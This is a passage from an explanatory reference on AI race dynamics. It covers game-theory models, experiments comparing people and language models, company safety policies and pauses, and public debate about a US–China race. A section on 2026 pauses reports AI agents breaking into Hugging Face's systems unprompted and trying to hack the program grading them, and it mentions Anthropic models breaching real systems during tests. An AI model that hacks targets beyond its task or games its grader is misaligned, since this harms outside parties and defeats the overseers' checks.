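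| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices, people | Unsafe choices, model at standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 56% | 2% |

The model's predictions are off by 35 to 55 percentage points, while a guess of 50 percent for every group would have been off by 6 to 14.

To bring the model's predictions closer to people's choices, Fernández Domingos and Han raised the rate at which simulated players switch strategy at random to 5 percent. They also reduced the effect of earnings on copying, so that a player has only a 52.5 percent chance of imitating someone who earns 10 units more. With these settings, the model reproduces the general pattern of more unsafe play at 10 percent risk and little difference between 60 and 90 percent. But if earnings had no effect on copying, the four strategies would become equally common, and half of all choices would be unsafe whatever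 the risk. Reducing that effect therefore moves the predictions from 99 and 2 percent towards 50, and people's choices were already not far from 50.

Accommodation means adjusting a theory to fit known data. In a prediction, the theorist commits to an answer before seeing the data. Accommodation usually deserves less weight than prediction because a flexible model can fit many possible results even when it is wrong, which keeps the likelihood ratio close to 1. Here the researchers could adjust two settings and choose among strategies to match three numbers.

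Whether a theory could have been adjusted to fit a result matters more than which came first, though. In 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. This was strong evidence because the theory had no setting that Einstein could have adjusted to get the right answer.

The 10 percent group came closest to testing a prediction. The researchers added it after an updated model suggested that differences would be clearer at a lower risk. But almost any theory implies that people will take more risks when the maximum penalty is a sixth as likely, so the result hardly favours this model over others.

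To test the model properly, the researchers would have to fix the four strategies and both settings, then publish numerical predictions for untried conditions, such as a maximum risk of 30 percent or an unsafe speed of three steps. They would recruit all the groups at the same time and assign players to them at random. The model should also predict more accurately than a simple baseline, such as a forecast that 58 percent of choices will be unsafe in every condition.

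Testing the exploratory findings would take a different design. To find out whether falling behind makes people reckless, an experimenter could give one randomly chosen player in each pair a head start of half a step. To find out whether players copy their rivals, the experimenter could pair them with a program that plays a fixed list of moves. To measure how much of the unsafe play is due to competition, half of the races could split the prize equally between the players, regardless of who came first.

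### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models. A researcher who used models in place of people would therefore have overestimated how often people choose unsafe development with the Gemini models and underestimated it with the Claude models.

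GPT-5.4-nano's average came within two points of the human average, but its games often unfolded differently. The researchers grouped all the games by how they unfolded and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, whereas about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into just two. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so hardly any of its games were close to its average of 33 percent.

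The models' play also depended heavily on how the instructions described the company's executive. The researchers used six descriptions, ranging from very cautious to very daring. Switching from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An analyst could therefore get almost any answer from some of these models by choosing how to describe the executive. People's own attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambles, made almost no difference to how they played.

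People had to pass a comprehension test before they could play, and 27 of the 471 recruits failed. The researchers gave a more thorough test to only one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its play also depended on the story used to present the game. It never played unsafely when the story was about technology companies, but it did so up to a third of the time under other stories with identical rules.

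In another test the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, Qwen played differently under six of the stories than it did with no story, but the stories made no difference when Q meant safe. Qwen understood this version of the game so poorly that its moves are not evidence of strategy. Larger models probably follow the game much better, but the study did not run the same tests on the seven.

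*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, all of which reported a measurable difference. None of the studies covered contests in which every competitor spends resources to win a prize, which are among the standard games closest to an AI race. Better models may not remove the difference, because according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), earlier research found that more capable models behave more deterministically, which would make their behavior even less varied than people's.

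*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had language models play out nuclear crises, argues for such simulations because models can play thousands of games, while collecting as much evidence from history would take decades. The paper supports using them only if researchers first calibrate the models by establishing where they reason like people and where they don't. For AI races, that would require data on how executives and heads of government decide under pressure, because a model calibrated to online players would at best behave like those players.

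Experiments on language models are better evidence about language models than about people. If a company lets an AI system make some of its decisions about speed and safety, an experiment on that system studies the actual decision-maker, and the system's sensitivity to wording becomes an important finding. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes a CIA research project in which people already play war games alongside or against language-model characters.

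### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In one of the evolutionary models, safe development depended on users who trusted developers only when the regulator had a good record. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* tested this conditional trust with language models. GPT-4o played the users, developers and regulators in some runs, and Mistral Large played them in others.

In single-round games with GPT-4o, conditional trust led to more trust, safer development and more enforcement. With Mistral Large, however, users stopped trusting, developers broke the rules and regulators stopped enforcing them. In ten-round games without conditional trust, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first and then became less cooperative, while with Mistral Large their cooperation fell at first and later recovered.

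The researchers warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results, but they also advise regulators to show that they are dependable. The advice is sensible, but the experiment adds very little support for it, because the effect of a regulator's reputation reversed when the researchers switched models. They suggest that the models' answers may reflect real public attitudes to regulators in the training text. Nobody has tested this, and if it is true, an opinion poll would measure those attitudes more directly.

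### A tabletop race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, played around a table with cards and dice. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, which represent governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games over four years.

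They report that the companies generally ended up racing. Company teams often stressed safety when they talked to governments but gave it low priority in their own decisions. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that changes of power in the United States also had a large effect on the race.

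The project's designers built a race into the game by choosing rival teams and a powerful technology for them to pursue, so the project can't "validate" growing alarm about runaway competition, although Axios wrote that it does. The people who ran the games also drew the lessons, and there were no comparison games with, for example, a smaller prize or a way to verify promises. If a race emerges in most of 43 such games, the cause could be human nature, the rules, the facilitators or players doing what they thought the game was about.

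The game is good at producing ideas that a modeller might have missed. Players in the online experiment could only choose between two buttons, while a team at the table can promise safety in public and neglect it in private, or attack the leader. The basic evolutionary model includes neither move. Researchers can test these ideas elsewhere, for example by comparing what companies tell governments about safety with how they divide their computing power.

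### From paid players to companies and states

Experiments with online players can show that an assumption about behaviour is wrong, or at least not generally true. If a model predicts that people will switch to safe behaviour when the risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but players with clear instructions and real money at stake don't, the model's supporters need to explain why executives would. An experiment can also show that a mechanism such as copying a rival occurs in people, which is a reason to look for it in companies.

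Estimating how strong a mechanism would be in an AI company is much harder. The players in this experiment were strangers with a mean age of 28 who competed for £2 and could not talk to each other. They knew the exact odds of a setback, which no AI developer does. An AI company has a board, investors, lawyers and safety staff who may disagree with its chief executive, and its leaders can talk to their rivals. Higher stakes could make people more careful or make the prize harder to resist, so it isn't clear which way the small payments bias the result.

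The experiment also left out harm to others, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, so when the maximum risk was 90 percent, the loser could end up with more than the winner. Suppose one player is always unsafe and the other plays safe in the first round and unsafe after that. The first player wins but can expect only about 12 units, because the prize will probably be lost. The second loses by half a step and keeps about 17. In a real race, an unsafe system from the company in second place could still do great damage.

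The difference between elites and ordinary people may be a smaller problem than it seems. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. But those experiments mostly asked individuals to respond to hypothetical situations, whereas organisations make the decisions in an AI race. A more informative experiment would have teams of former officials and technology managers play the race, let them negotiate, and penalise every team when one makes an unsafe choice.

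## What AI companies and governments have been observed to do

Race models tend to share five assumptions about AI developers: skipping precautions makes a developer faster, developers react to one another, the winner takes most of the reward, a disaster hurts whoever caused it, and someone can detect unsafe conduct. The public record from 2025 and 2026 contains information on all five, although the companies wrote much of it.

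### What precautions cost

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models, whereas they had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Decoder reported that month that OpenAI's new safety framework includes automated tests. Automation can shorten testing without making it worse, so the drop in testing time may overstate the drop in care.

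These figures allow a rough guess at the speed gain in Han and colleagues' evolutionary model. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build an AI model. Six months of testing makes the cycle 18 months long, and a week makes it about 12.25, so cutting testing from six months to a week makes the company about 1.47 times as fast. But if its researchers build the next model while testers examine the current one, testing delays sales but hardly slows development, and the speed gain is close to 1. Outsiders would need the company's schedules to tell which case is closer to reality.

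Some precautions use computing power instead of time. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations and block help with chemical and biological weapons. The version it described in early 2025 added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, and its successor a year later added about 1 percent. Anthropic (2026) describes the overall cost of its safeguards at that level as reasonable, but doubts that this will last. The next levels of safeguards might require protection against the most capable state hackers, which one company probably can't achieve alone.

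Safety work can also improve a product. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-3 on human ratings of its answers, a method that grew partly out of safety research. People preferred answers from a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A company that had skipped this work to save time would have fallen behind. But customers don't notice protection against spies, so the assumption that precautions slow a developer down is more plausible for that kind of precaution.

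### How developers respond to rivals

Developers react to one another's releases. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases. This shows a developer speeding up in response to a rival, but the race models also assume that developers change their precautions.

AI companies have written responses to competitors into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

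Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment because of a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor.

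This resembles what a race model predicts, although Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do and wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen". It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and tests that could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A company that found its promise too burdensome could also have blamed competition, so the explanation is only modest evidence that competition caused the change.

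In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until it can do the same. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the case that most worries race modellers. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

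Rivals copy precautions as well. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Amodei says this happens partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but a rival could check it against its hiring records.

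### Pauses and calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to hack the program grading them.

OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It did so partly because its next system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Anthropic also paused some training after incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Earlier, in July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone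 would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it the next month.

These delays count against any model in which a developer slows down only if its rivals do. They fit a model in which the danger is high enough for a company to hold back alone, but they could also be explained by a company repairing its security after an embarrassing breach. Neither company has said how much the pauses slowed its overall progress.

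Employees were the first to call publicly for a slower pace. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the wording.

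Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, six companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary.

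Critics doubted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in keeping its competitors behind it. That can't explain why companies that were behind agreed, but they gave up nothing by agreeing. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had predicted that Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk endorsed Amodei's call three months later, but that doesn't refute the prediction, because he could endorse a slowdown without slowing down himself.

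In the two-company game at the start of this reference, each company does better if its rival slows down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself. Sincere and insincere companies would therefore both call for restraint, so such calls are weak evidence of sincerity. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

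### Who wins and who gets hurt

The AI market doesn't yet look like a contest with one winner. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 percent. Released models have also been close in quality. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index compared models using a ranking based on users' choices between two anonymous answers. The gap between the first and tenth models shrank from 11.9 to 5.4 percent in a year, and only 0.7 percent separated the top two.

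In a race to more advanced AI, a small lead could still grow instead of disappearing if a company's AI speeds up that company's research. Anthropic says its Claude models account for more than 80 percent of contributions to its codebase (Quartz, 2026). This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but Claude could write most of the code without doing most of the research, and rivals have similar tools.

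Governments describe their AI goals differently. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". A month later China's government set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027, the kind of goal many countries can reach at once. But China also spends heavily on its own chips and models, so the target doesn't show that it is indifferent to who leads. The American position is also mixed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fears about hacking twice forced officials to improvise regulation that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over one of OpenAI's.

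The Hugging Face incident directly harmed an outside company, and the developer lost training time and some of its reputation. This doesn't fit the usual assumption that a disaster ruins either the unsafe company alone or all the competitors. Amodei calls the economic damage minimal but thinks a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One small accident is weak evidence of who would bear a loss that large.

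### Who can detect unsafe conduct

A developer can miss unsafe behaviour by its own systems. Anthropic announced that it had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests, but only after OpenAI's disclosure. A regulator relying on company reports would not have heard about these breaches before then.

The number of disclosed incidents doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went undetected. An evaluator could estimate the rate by staging breaches and counting how many a company's monitors catch. If they catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80 percent, though only for breaches like the staged ones.

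The table lists the quantities that race models need and the closest thing anyone could observe.

| Model parameter | Nearest observable quantity | Does anyone measure it? | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed gain from skipping precautions | Development time and computing power spent on each precaution | For a few safeguards, mostly in computing power | Developers |
| Disaster probability | Incidents and near misses per million agent runs | Some incidents are public, but not the number of runs | Developers and victims |
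| Detection probability | Share of staged breaches that monitors catch | No industry-wide figure | Developers and embedded evaluators |
| Decisiveness | How often the leader still leads a year later | For released products only | Testing organisations and market analysts |
| Number of racers | Developers within, say, six months of the best model | For released models only | Testing organisations; chip and cloud suppliers |
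| Hostility | What a developer would give up to stop a rival winning | No | Executives, boards and governments |
| Time lag before capabilities become visible | Days from first internal use to release or disclosure | Occasionally | Developers and embedded evaluators |

Even the easier rows require judgement. Moving the cut-off from six months to twelve could raise the number of developers counted in the race from four to ten. The lag between training and release can also be long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so a ranking of public models in early 2023 left out OpenAI's strongest model.

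The probability of disaster is the hardest to estimate, because the chance of a huge incident can't be calculated from a count of small ones. Direct tests of dangerous abilities have not solved this. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

### The missile gap

Competitors act on beliefs about each other that can be badly wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American fear of Soviet missiles as an example of a race with private information. That fear is unusually well documented because the United States has since declassified its intelligence estimates.

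In late 1957 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 election campaign. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers, but the official American estimate that June was still 50 to 100. Satellite photographs brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 by September, although Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50.

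The Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles if the threat was large, generally gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. This is a reason to ask who benefits from an estimate of a rival's progress, though it doesn't prove bad faith. Secrecy can also lead to underestimates. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for that test.

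The United States knew by late 1961 that it was ahead, but it kept building and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place by 1967. A modeller who assumed that only the false belief that the country was behind had caused the build-up would have predicted a much smaller force.

AI companies probably can't hide their position for as long, because they sell their models and researchers move between companies. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving the industry in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But a few months of secrecy matter more when a new model can overtake its rivals in that time.

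### What observation can't establish

If the companies that signed the White House accord test their models for longer in 2027, the accord might be the cause, but so might the summer's incidents, the embedded evaluators or pressure from employees. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know what the same companies would have done without the accord, and nobody can observe that.

Comparing regulated companies with unregulated ones doesn't reliably show the effects of regulation. The leading developers mostly sell in the same markets, so rules such as California's and the European Union's apply to nearly all of them. Governments also tend to intervene where they see the most danger. If the models that worried American officials in the summer of 2026 go on to cause more incidents than others, a simple comparison would make it look as if regulation caused the incidents.

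In a race, a rule for one company can also change what its rival does, so comparing the two companies can give a misleading measure of the rule's effect. Suppose two companies each test for four weeks, and a rule makes one of them test for eight. If the unregulated company cuts its testing to two weeks to get ahead, the difference between them is six weeks, but average testing rises only from four weeks to five. If it also becomes more cautious and tests for six weeks, the difference is only two weeks, but the average rises to seven. Judged by the difference, the rule looks three times as effective in the first case, even though it raised average testing by less.

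A researcher could find this pattern by comparing records from before and after the rule if nothing else had changed in the meantime. But much in AI changes within months, so the researcher still has to estimate how long both companies would have tested without the rule. A race model can supply that estimate only by assuming how each company responds to the other, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

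## How AI race models have been used in public argument

Commentators often say which game AI developers or governments are playing as though they had observed it. Daily Baltic, for example, headlined a column by the Estonian technology commentator Kristjan Port *AI developers face a classic prisoner's dilemma* (2026). Port's own argument was more careful. He noted that rivals who expect to meet again can do well by cooperating and then copying each other's last move, but that this strategy doesn't help players who meet only once.

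Babic and Wong (2026) argued in *Fortune* that AI competition between countries resembles a stag hunt, a game with two equilibria in which cooperation depends on trust. For the United States and China, the reward for cooperating (the "stag") is partly the gains from trade and partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat from the other side.

Whether an AI race is called a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma affects policy, because a credible promise to cooperate can be enough to get both countries to cooperate in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

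### Four accounts of the race between the United States and China

The bleakest account comes from RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the US government. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and the chance of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only in the final version, in which misuse and loss of control together endanger both countries. Someone who reads only the first version will therefore take away nearly the opposite advice from what the last version supports.

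The first result also assumes that sabotage works. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that the threat of sabotage could deter both countries from trying to dominate AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, replies that this threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If that is right, sabotage would probably achieve little in Root's game too.

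Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. That can't be true in a prisoner's dilemma played once, unless the danger is large enough to change the payoffs or there is a reliable way to detect cheating. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) addresses the second condition, arguing that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether they are right is a question about inspections and engineering, which game theory can't settle.

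In an online essay of August 2026, a philosophy teacher denied that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The teacher assumed that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so two racers are no more dangerous than one. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

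The formula is a good answer to people who say that an agreement makes sense only if catastrophe is more likely than not. It doesn't justify the essay's conclusion that everyone should stop calling the race a prisoner's dilemma, because below the cutoff the race is still a prisoner's dilemma under the formula, as noted in the essay's own footnote. The essay also relies on the probabilities of catastrophe that heads of AI companies have stated in public, but an agreement with China would depend on what governments believe.

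Roussel and colleagues give the most detailed account. They express the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and they compare pausing with a race that carries a 15 percent risk. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these cutoffs:

| Uncertainty setting | Both race if the cost is | Either both pause or both race | Both pause if the cost is |
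|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

If a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, the states have a trust problem in the first row but pause without any agreement in the second. The rows differ in one setting, which Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In their equations, however, one of the two states always builds it. The setting only determines how likely the leading state is to win (the decisiveness of the race), which nobody has measured.

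Calling one of the two choices "pausing" is also misleading, because when both states pause in this model, one of them still wins, with a perfectly safe system. If a moratorium instead left both states where they are now, a state that broke it would be sure to win. If each state also valued staying where it is halfway between winning and losing, the first cutoff in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 2.3. Mutual restraint would still be possible, but it would take a greater fear of catastrophe.

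Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This affiliation is a reason to check their assumptions, which is easy because they published every formula. Their article for a wider audience, *The Selfish Moratorium*, keeps the main qualification, that restraint serves a state's interests only "under specific, identifiable conditions".

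### How one assumption changes the game

An invented example shows how people who agree on every payoff can still disagree about which game is being played. The winner of a race between two countries gains 10 and the loser loses 10. In a catastrophe, each loses a further 100. If both countries pause, neither gains or loses. A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning.

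Let p be the probability of catastrophe when both race. The missing number is the probability when only one does. It could be p/2, because each racer adds its own share of the danger, or it could be the full p, because one careless developer is enough. With p at 0.15, country A can expect the following:

| Choices | Each racer adds p/2 | One racer brings the full p |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
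| A races, B pauses | 2.5 | −5 |
| A pauses, B races | −17.5 | −25 |
| Both race | −15 | −15 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma because A does better by racing no matter what B does. The right-hand column is a trust problem because A does better by matching B's choice.

The general cutoffs come from comparing what a country gains by racing with the expected harm it adds. Racing gains 10 against a rival that pauses. It also gains 10 against a rival that races, because it replaces a certain loss of 10 with an even chance of winning or losing. If each racer adds p/2 to the danger, racing adds 50p to a country's expected harm whatever the rival does, so it is the better choice when p is below 0.2. If one racer is enough to create the full danger p, racing against a rival that pauses adds 100p, so it is the better choice only when p is below 0.1. Racing against a rival that is already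 racing then adds no danger, so it is always the better choice.

| Value of p | Equilibrium if each racer adds p/2 | Equilibrium if one racer brings the full p |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Both race | Both race |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| Above 0.2 | Both pause | Both pause or both race |

At p = 0.15, someone who believes the middle column should ask for a treaty that penalizes racing by more than 2.5, which would be enough to make both countries pause. Someone who believes the right-hand column should ask for inspectors, since neither country wants to race if it is confident that the other won't. At p = 0.25, no treaty is necessary in the middle column, because convincing each government of the danger is enough. In the right-hand column, both countries may go on racing even if they fully understand the danger, because stopping alone wouldn't reduce it.

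Which column is more realistic depends on where the danger comes from. A second racer might add little danger if the source is a flaw in a method that every developer uses, but it could add about as much as the first if the danger comes from separate incidents, such as the theft of a dangerous model.

A third possibility is that a country without a rival takes much more care. If a lone racer brought only a quarter of the danger, then for any p between about 0.13 and 0.4 exactly one country would race in equilibrium. Each country would do better to race if its rival paused and to pause if its rival raced. Game theorists call this chicken, and the advantage goes to whichever country first makes it clear that it won't stop. Nobody has tested any of these assumptions about how danger grows with the number of racers.

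The August essay's formula leaves out how the harm from losing affects the trust that restraint requires, though that harm has no effect on when mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. In the right-hand column of the example at p = 0.15, a country should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 67 percent likely to pause. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, this threshold would be 80 percent. With the harm at 10, doubling p to 0.3 would lower the threshold to 33 percent.

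Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make the assumption in the right-hand column. In spite of their title, they find two possible games. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and otherwise a trust problem. Here A and B are the values of arriving first and second, c is the cost of the shared risk, and x is a cautious country's chance of beating one that accelerates. With the payoffs above and x close to 0, the cutoff is again p = 0.1. If accelerating raises a country's chance of winning only from 50 to 75 percent, the cutoff falls to 0.05.

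The paper calls this model "mathematically neutral", and the model is meant to be useful to policymakers on both sides of the debate. The algebra is neutral, but the assumption that one accelerating country creates the whole risk by itself favours the trust problem. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations and says that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. It also acknowledges that the countries might disagree about the risk, or that the second to arrive might have the advantage.

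A 2025 issue of RAND's newsletter for "policy people", *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, introduced the paper under the heading "Competition or Cooperation?". This heading is a fairer summary than the paper's own title, which someone could easily cite as proof that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### A theoretical model in the news

The University of Chicago announced the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article whose headline ends in "new study finds". The researchers worked out the consequences of a set of assumptions, though the headline could lead readers to think they had examined AI companies' budgets or safety records. One assumption is that whatever a firm spends on speed it can't spend on safety, so the trade-off in the headline was part of the model from the start.

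The article below the headline is fairly careful. It explains that the researchers built a model, states two starting assumptions, and often uses words such as "suggests" and "may". The researchers' quoted remarks are firmer. Dziuda says the race becomes riskier the more firms there are, without adding "in our model".

Bueno de Mesquita uses the model to suggest that companies that call for regulation may want rules that bind everyone because such rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. This is a plausible motive for the 2026 calls to slow down, and the model shows that it makes sense for a company to have it. But a company that was simply frightened, or that wanted to burden smaller competitors with paperwork, would make the same calls, so they are poor evidence for the model. Comparing what companies ask for in public with what their lobbyists ask for in private would be more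 informative.

The article also makes a claim that is easier to test, that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response. The pauses of summer 2026 aren't a clean test of this, because Anthropic paused some of its training after incidents of its own as well as after OpenAI's pause. A better test would be a costly commitment by one company when its rivals had no separate reason to slow down.

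According to the article, Switzerland is advancing a project similar to the publicly supported, safety-first one in the model. Private competitors in the model can respond to such a project by being more careful, but the existence of a Swiss project with similar aims is not evidence that real competitors would do so.

### Sprints and marathons

In 2021, members of Han's group presented their evolutionary simulation to general readers in The Conversation. They wrote that there are hundreds of AI races and that their research sought to determine which ones governments should regulate. They advised regulating short races, or "sprints", first, because competitors who skip precautions always win them. They advised more leniency with long races, or "marathons", because regulation could stifle innovation in them.

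The public version of the model included the caveats that it was theoretical, that the races were hypothetical and that the winner was assumed to take everything. But it left out the original model's condition that regulating a short race helps only when the danger to a reckless company is between two thresholds. A minister who knew only the public version could regulate races that, according to the model, should be left alone.

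The researchers also wrote that they varied the model's inputs to "predict how real-world AI races might pan out". This presents a projection as a forecast, since none of the inputs came from a real race. The headline, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, goes further and describes how actual developers behave, though the simulation contains no data about them. Editors usually write headlines, so the researchers may not have chosen it.

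Even with its conditions included, the advice would be hard to follow, because a regulator would need to know how long a race will last while it is still under way. The best-known estimate for advanced AI was much less certain than its audience thought.

### The equations behind AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research while the United States races China. The story has two endings that depend on what the government does, and in one of them the AI kills everyone. *AI 2027* shaped public discussion of the race by putting a date on it, though it isn't a game-theoretic model because it has no payoffs or equilibria. The date was based partly on a numerical model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

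One of the forecasters' two methods used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task the AI completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In one version, each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

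A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. However many of them there are, their total never exceeds

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On the forecast's curve, each doubling of the AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first ten doublings take about 29 months and raise the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours. Infinitely many more fit into the next 16 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, even if the AI starts with tasks of a billionth of a second. The forecasters gave this curve a probability of about 40 percent. They treated the 10 percent figure as certain, although the date depends heavily on it.

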